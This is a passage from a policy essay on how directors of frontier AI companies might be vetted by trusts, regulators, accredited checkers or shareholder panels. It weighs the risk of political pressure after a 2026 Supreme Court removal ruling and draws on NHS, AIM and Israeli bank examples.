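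The government's influence is also easier for the public to see at U.S. Steel than at TikTok. U.S. Steel's charter sets out the government's powers, so anyone can read them and object. The powers at TikTok came from a decision on a single deal, and outsiders know little about what officials asked for in the negotiations.

### A regulator the president can dismiss

Congress used to let the president dismiss members of some regulatory agencies only for a good reason, such as neglecting their duties. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court voted 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which such protections rested.

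The majority reasoned that the president must be able to remove the commissioners because they use his power. Otherwise, in its view, they would not be accountable to him, and he would not be accountable to voters for what they do. A federal regulator that approved or refused directors would almost certainly use the same kind of power. Congress could still set the regulator's criteria and procedures, but a president could dismiss an official who followed them and look for a more helpful replacement.

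The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts gave the Reserve and the federal courts as examples of offices that don't necessarily have executive power. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in her job while her lawsuit continues, by a vote of 5–4 according to Texas Standard. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that decision as a narrow ruling on her right to argue her case.

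Congress might try to give an AI regulator the same independence as the Federal Reserve, or give the Federal Reserve the job. Neither option looks safe, because licensing directors is much more like the work of the Federal Trade Commission than like setting interest rates, and a court could well say so.

An independent body that only advised Congress might still be lawful. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes the majority as saying that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Such a body could investigate Halvorsen and publish its opinion, leaving the decision to the company, its trust or its shareholders. If it could block her appointment, it would probably be using executive power.

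State regulators are another possibility, because *Slaughter* concerned the president. A state could protect its regulator from dismissal by the governor if its constitution allowed this, although Congress could override the state's law. Countries such as Britain can also set their own rules on dismissal.

### How well the safeguards would work

Since a president could probably dismiss the regulator, much would depend on rules that limit what any regulator can do.

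**Narrow criteria** would make it harder for the government to reject a critic. Congress could let the regulator reject someone only for listed reasons, such as a conviction for fraud, a hidden financial conflict or no relevant experience. The two Anthropic rulings show how much wording can matter. A law that let officials reject anyone who might "otherwise harm the public interest" would give them nearly unlimited discretion. But a short list of factual tests would also let through an honest, experienced candidate with terrible judgment. Officials could still apply the list selectively, by searching a critic's finances for a minor mistake and ignoring the same mistake in an ally's.

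**A deadline with approval by default** would limit how long an official could delay. If the official hasn't decided on Halvorsen within 60 days, she joins the board. British bank regulators can pause their deadline while they wait for information, but an unfriendly official could easily use that power to keep delaying. Congress could allow only one pause of fixed length. Default approval would also let a president who wanted weak vetting cut the regulator's budget so that candidates got through unchecked.

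**Published reasons** let critics and courts test the government's claims. Michael's memo helped Anthropic in California because the judge could compare its claims with the Pentagon's emails and earlier security reviews. An official can still write a false reason. To spare refused candidates public embarrassment, the regulator could give Halvorsen and the court the full reasons and publish a shorter version. Publishing reasons wouldn't help much against an unwritten threat, or when a company had avoided nominating her.

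If the regulator could only object to candidates, officials would have to act openly to keep someone off a board. They would gain nothing by delaying, and they couldn't threaten to remove sitting directors. They could still object to one candidate after another until the company proposed an ally, but a journalist or judge could examine the pattern of objections. However, nobody could remove a director whose serious dishonesty came to light a year after their appointment, unless the law allowed it in narrow circumstances.

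**A panel with several members** would make a private bargain harder, because an official who wanted to trade Halvorsen's approval for a contract concession would need colleagues to agree. Many American commissions also reserve seats for members of both parties, but this protects much less after *Slaughter*, since a president can dismiss members of the other party. NPR reports that Trump had already fired Democratic members of other agencies, including those that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. Congress could have the regulator draw each panel at random from a large group of experts, so that a president would have to dismiss many people to be sure of a result, though he might still control whoever appointed the experts.

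**Court review** is the strongest remedy for an open refusal or withdrawal, but it is slow and uncertain. Nearly nine months after Anthropic sued, it still didn't know whether the second designation would be upheld. Judges may also defer to officials who cite national security. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

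Congress could improve court review by letting a sitting director stay on during an appeal, unless the regulator convinced a judge that the danger was urgent. A threat to withdraw approval just before a vote would then have much less force. New candidates such as Halvorsen are harder to help, because letting them join while they appealed would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

These rules would do little about companies that choose politically acceptable directors without being asked, because there is no official decision to limit, publish or overturn. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard from trade associations whose members feared being treated like Anthropic. That fear already gives companies a reason to appoint friends of the government, and a regulator with power over their boards would give them another.

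### The case for giving the state a say

Founders and investors also have political views, so keeping officials away from board seats wouldn't keep politics out. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. A founder who controls a company's board can choose directors who share the founder's political views, and voters can't remove the founder.

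A government with a power over appointments could impose its political preferences on every leading developer at once, whereas a founder can impose them only on one company. The government could also back up its preferences with contracts, investigations and criminal law. Boards with different biases may be safer than boards that all want to please the same president.

The state also has a legitimate interest in who runs these companies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", NPR reports. Most governments would want to know who oversees a private laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, and few people would call that interference. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank has cited Anthropic's warnings to support the government's case.

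When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that it would not bend to "either business or political pressure" over safety, according to Hindustan Times. That promise is reassuring if Anthropic's judgment is good, but keeping it would make the company harder to correct if its judgment is bad, and the public has no vote on its directors.

The danger from frontier AI gives a government a strong reason to keep out a director who secretly works for a hostile country or has lied about past safety failures, but a much weaker reason to care whether a director supports the president's defence policy.

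The hard cases lie between these. Suppose a candidate thinks that safety testing mostly wastes time. One official could reasonably call this a political opinion, and another could call it proof that she is unfit to oversee a dangerous technology. A regulator could test only whether she understands a worrying result, without asking for her opinions, but she might understand it and still vote to release the model.

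## Would two gatekeepers work better than one?

If a trust or a company vets directors by itself, nobody else can catch its mistakes, and if a regulator does, politicians could abuse its power. Giving two bodies a say in each appointment might help with both problems. But a second approval adds little if it rests on the same information as the first, or if the same people control both bodies.

### How many unfit people a second check would catch

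Suppose a trust vets 100 candidates for board seats, 20 of whom are unfit. (All figures in this example are invented.) The trust wrongly passes 30% of the unfit and wrongly rejects 10% of the fit, so 6 unfit and 72 fit candidates get through. Of those 78, 7.7% are unfit.

A regulator of the same quality then investigates the 78 from scratch. On average it passes 1.8 of the unfit people and 64.8 of the fit ones, which cuts the unfit share to 2.7%. But the trust and the regulator reject 15.2 of the 80 fit candidates between them, so wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 19%.

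The regulator stops another 4.2 unfit people but also rejects 7.2 fit ones, a worse ratio than the trust's, which stops 14 and rejects 8. The second check may still be worthwhile if one unfit director could do enormous harm. But few people understand how to test AI models, and if the regulator rejects a fit candidate who does, the board may not easily find another.

If the regulator reads the trust's file and agrees with it, the unfit share stays at 7.7%. Most real checks would fall between this and a fully independent check, but the public would see two approvals whichever kind the regulator did. Suppose four of the six unfit people who got past the trust had hidden something that only a former employer's records would reveal, and the regulator doesn't ask for those records either. It would pass all four, plus an average of 0.6 of the other two, and 6.6% of the people who pass both checks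 would be unfit.

In principle, one body could do just as well as two by running two separate investigations. A second body is useful because somebody might control the first. That protection fails if a chief executive's allies fill both, since both would approve the chief executive's friend. OpenAI comes fairly close to this problem, because the Foundation and the company whose directors it appoints have nearly the same board.

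### A regulator that checked the paperwork

England's health service is an example of a regulator relying on the employer's work. Since November 2014, NHS hospital organisations have had to satisfy themselves that their directors are fit, while the Care Quality Commission holds them to account, according to NHS Employers' *Fit and proper person regulation (FPPR)*. In January 2014, the government had promised a stronger system in which the commission would be able "to bar directors who are unfit", as quoted in evidence published by the Thirlwall Inquiry into events at a hospital in Chester.

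The barrister Tom Kark examined the system in the *Kark review of the fit and proper persons test* (2019). The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that the commission looked at how an employer reached its decision, not whether the director was any good. Nobody kept a central database or a continuous history of each director, so a new employer might never learn why someone had left their last job. Hempsons' *A review of the Fit and Proper Persons Test* quotes Kark's conclusion that the test "does not ensure directors are fit for the post they hold".

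NHS England's *Appendix 1* records that the government accepted his proposals for a central database and compulsory references. Both would give a vetter evidence that did not come from the candidate.

### Three ways to divide the work

The table sets out three combinations that could work at an AI developer. The ways of breaking a deadlock are suggestions.

| Design | Who acts first | Who can block | Who breaks a deadlock |
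|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and regulator | The trust chooses a candidate | The regulator, by objecting before a deadline | A tribunal, if the trust contests the objection |
| Company and accredited checker | The nominating committee certifies a candidate | The checker, by refusing to confirm the certificate | The body that accredits the checker |
| Panel and shareholders | The panel clears more candidates than there are seats | The panel, by leaving someone out; shareholders, by voting against | The vote count, with the runner-up in reserve |

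### A trust chooses and a regulator may object

Under this design, Anthropic's trust could keep its present power to choose directors. Each director it chose would join the board after, say, 60 days unless the regulator objected on one of a few listed grounds. The regulator would have more power than the attorneys general have over OpenAI's directors, but less than the defence-security agency has over directors of foreign-owned contractors.

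The trust and the regulator might keep disagreeing. *Appointing Directors in Government Companies* (2024), from the Israeli think tank Kohelet Policy Forum, addresses a similar problem. It proposes deadlines for the minister who picks directors of state-owned companies and for the committee that reviews them. The decision passes to parliament's finance committee if the minister runs out of time, and to the full cabinet if the review committee does.

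If an AI developer's founders could fill any seat left empty for six months, they would have a reason to hope for disputes between the trust and the regulator. It would be safer to let the trust's candidate join the board if the regulator misses its deadline. If the regulator does object, a tribunal should decide only whether the objection meets the legal grounds, so that the trust still makes every choice of candidate.

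### The company certifies and an accredited firm checks

The London Stock Exchange uses accredited checkers on AIM, its market for smaller companies. The exchange's *AIM Rules for Companies* (2026) requires every AIM company to retain a nominated adviser, a corporate finance firm that the exchange has approved.

Under the London Stock Exchange's *AIM Rules for Nominated Advisers* (2026), the adviser should investigate each director when a company joins the market, and each proposed new director later. The adviser normally sends them questionnaires, then tests the answers by checking references and searching press and company records. It also considers whether the board as a whole suits the company. Nobody from the adviser may sit on the client's board, and the exchange can fine the adviser or remove it from the register.

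The adviser cannot formally veto a new director, but it can resign or tell the exchange that the company no longer belongs on the market. Under an older version of the rules, described in The Lawyer's *Retention and role of a nominated adviser*, the exchange suspended trading in a company that lost its adviser and gave it a month to find another. An AI developer with no listed shares would not face that threat, so a law would have to make a director's appointment depend on the checker's confirmation. The independent assessors that the FRONTIER Act would license might be able to check directors.

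A company and its adviser can both miss the same fact, as they did at Telit Communications. Its chief executive, Oozi Cats, had an old American indictment under an earlier spelling of his name, Uzi Katz. Pinsent Masons' *Technology company censured for breaches of AIM listing rules* reports that he hid this from Telit, which therefore could not tell its advisers. The London Stock Exchange censured Telit in July 2019 but waived a £350,000 fine because of the difficulties the board and its advisers had faced, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AIM company censured for breach of AIM rules* (2019). An investigator who asked to see his old passports might have spotted the other spelling.

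Sometimes the checker is at fault. In another case, the London Stock Exchange found that an adviser had submitted a company's admission paperwork before finishing its own checks. The company picks its adviser and usually wants a quick answer, so a slow or strict adviser may lose clients. An AI law could avoid this by having the accrediting body assign a checker to each case.

The checker also needs the right skills. Responding to the exchange's latest proposals, the Chartered Governance Institute's *AIM Notice 63* (2026) points out that advisers mostly qualify through experience of share deals. The institute has heard that some lack the experience to advise on governance once a company has joined the market. Likewise, a firm that is good at tracing a candidate's investments might not be able to tell whether the candidate understands a model's test results.

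### Shareholders elect from a panel's list

Israel has an independent panel for choosing directors at banks with no controlling shareholder. The Bank of Israel, the country's central bank, traces the panel to a law of March 2012. A retired judge proposed by the Minister of Justice chairs it, and the other permanent members are two economists or academics (Bank of Israel, 2024). The remaining two members are outside directors of the bank the panel is considering.

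The panel usually names more candidates than there are seats, so shareholders have a real choice, as ISS's *The Governance of Banking Boards in Israel* explains. Bank Leumi's *Immediate Report regarding the Convening of an Annual and Special General Meeting* (2025) describes one such election. The panel named five candidates for three seats in May 2025, and shareholders were to vote on each in September. A lottery would break any tie. The winners could take office only if the Supervisor of Banks approved them or did not object.

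If a winner can't take office, the seat goes to the candidate with the next most votes for the same type of seat, provided that person also won a majority. This keeps a blocked appointment from leaving the seat empty, but a supervisor who prefers the runner-up may be able to install them by objecting to the winner.

In August 2020 David Avner, the panel's only remaining member from Bank Hapoalim, resigned. He accused the outside members of changing the voting rules after the fact to get their preferred candidate, former Bank of Israel governor Stanley Fischer, onto the ballot. Globes' *C'tee member quits over Fischer candidacy to Hapoalim board* reports that the panel's lawyer found no fault in the procedure. The panel deliberates in secret, so outsiders had little way of telling who was right.

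Lida (2020), in *Drama at Bank Hapoalim Places Israel's Competitive Elections in the Spotlight*, describes a broader complaint that judges, academics and former officials tend to nominate people like themselves. Shareholders elected Fischer anyway that October, choosing four of the panel's six candidates, according to Globes' *Hapoalim shareholders elect Stanley Fischer to board* (2020). So the panel had not forced an unwanted director on them, though they could vote only for candidates it had approved. The panel and the supervisor are also less separate than they look, because the central bank employs the supervisor and its governor appoints the panel.

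Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy co-operative, has a panel with less power, since farmers can stand for election without going through it. When the panel began in 2016, it had an independent chair, one member chosen by the board and one by the shareholders' council (Scoop's *Independent Selection Panel Members Confirmed*). In 2020, farmers who bypassed the panel needed written support from 35 shareholders, and two of the six candidates took this route (Scoop's *Candidates for Fonterra Elections Announced* (2020)). Fonterra (2026) kept both routes for this year's election.

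A panel that can only recommend candidates can't shut out a critic, but it also can't keep out someone unfit. Nor can it guarantee a contested election. Fonterra (2024) announced only two candidates, both sitting directors, for two seats, though each still needed more than half the votes.

Like a regulator, a panel with the power to exclude candidates could enforce a minimum standard at Meta or SpaceX. But the controlling founder would probably pick whichever approved candidates seemed least likely to cause trouble.

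### Empty seats

Two checks take longer than one. Suppose the trust in the invented example needs three months per candidate and the regulator needs two, and the trust starts again whenever either rejects someone. Filling a seat then takes an average of 6.8 months with both checks, compared with 3.8 months with the trust alone. During a gap that long, Anthropic's trust could again lack a working majority on the board.

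Starting the selection process early helps avoid empty board seats. Bank Leumi scheduled its September 2025 vote partly to fill a seat that would not become vacant until the following January. A law could also let directors stay until their successors arrive, though this would help anyone who wanted to keep the old director. The vetting body can have vacancies too. The chair of Israel's panel stepped down a few months before his successor took over in April 2024.

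### Who answers for a mistake

When two bodies approve a bad director, each can blame the other. On AIM, the London Stock Exchange makes the company responsible for following the rules and says the adviser's role is not to "police" the company. The adviser owes its duties only to the exchange, so investors who lose money because of a dishonest director can't rely on them.

Giving each body its own questions would make it clearer which one to blame for a mistake. The trust could assess a director's judgment, for example, and the regulator could assess honesty and conflicts of interest. But only one body would then check for each problem. If half of the 20 unfit candidates have poor judgment and half have hidden conflicts, and each body catches 70% of the problems it looks for, six unfit people still get through. That is as many as with the trust alone, and the regulator still rejects some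 fit people. If specializing raised the catch rate to 90%, only two would get through, so dividing the questions makes sense if it makes each body much better at its own part.

### Pressure on two bodies

A second gatekeeper makes it harder for a government to install an ally but easier for it to keep out a critic. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of controlling each body's decision, and its success with one doesn't affect its chances with the other. It then has a 1% chance of controlling both, which it needs to install an ally, and a 19% chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to keep out a critic.

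Narrow grounds for objection and a fixed deadline would reduce the danger, but a gatekeeper may apply pressure without ever objecting. While Fischer was governor, the bank supervisor froze an appointment at Hapoalim five days after the bank made it, The Jerusalem Post reported. Fischer told a parliamentary committee that when supervisors want a bank to replace its senior managers, "This is generally done quietly".

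### A safety researcher who used to work there

Nora Feldt, a hypothetical AI safety researcher, spent five years at a developer and left two years ago after arguing that it should delay a model. She still owns $2 million of its shares, which she offers to sell, and two of her friends work on its safety team. She understands the company's tests better than any of its directors do. But under Nasdaq's three-year rule for former employees, she won't count as independent for another year.

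**With a trust and a regulator**, she would probably join the board. The trust wants someone who can challenge management, and her quarrel with the company is evidence that she would. The regulator obtains her leaving agreement and finds a clause that forbids her to criticise the company. Once the company cancels the clause and she sells her shares, the regulator has no grounds to object. If the law barred anyone with past ties, as the rules for defence contractors generally do, the regulator would have to object and the trust would need to find someone else.

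**With company certification and an accredited checker**, she might never become a candidate. The chief executive she argued with still runs the company, and the nominating committee has little reason to annoy him. The checker can expose a bad nominee, but it can't nominate anyone itself. If the committee did nominate her, the checker would confirm her experience but refuse to call her independent. She could then join the board but not any committee that had to be fully independent. The safety committee, where she would be most useful, might be one of those.

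**With a panel and shareholders**, the result would depend on who held the votes. A panel of retired judges and economists might find her too partisan, but a panel with one or two AI researchers would probably clear her. She would then run against, say, a retired finance chief. A controlling founder could defeat her by voting for him. At a company without a controlling founder, she would have to persuade investors to elect a director who had already tried to delay a profitable model.
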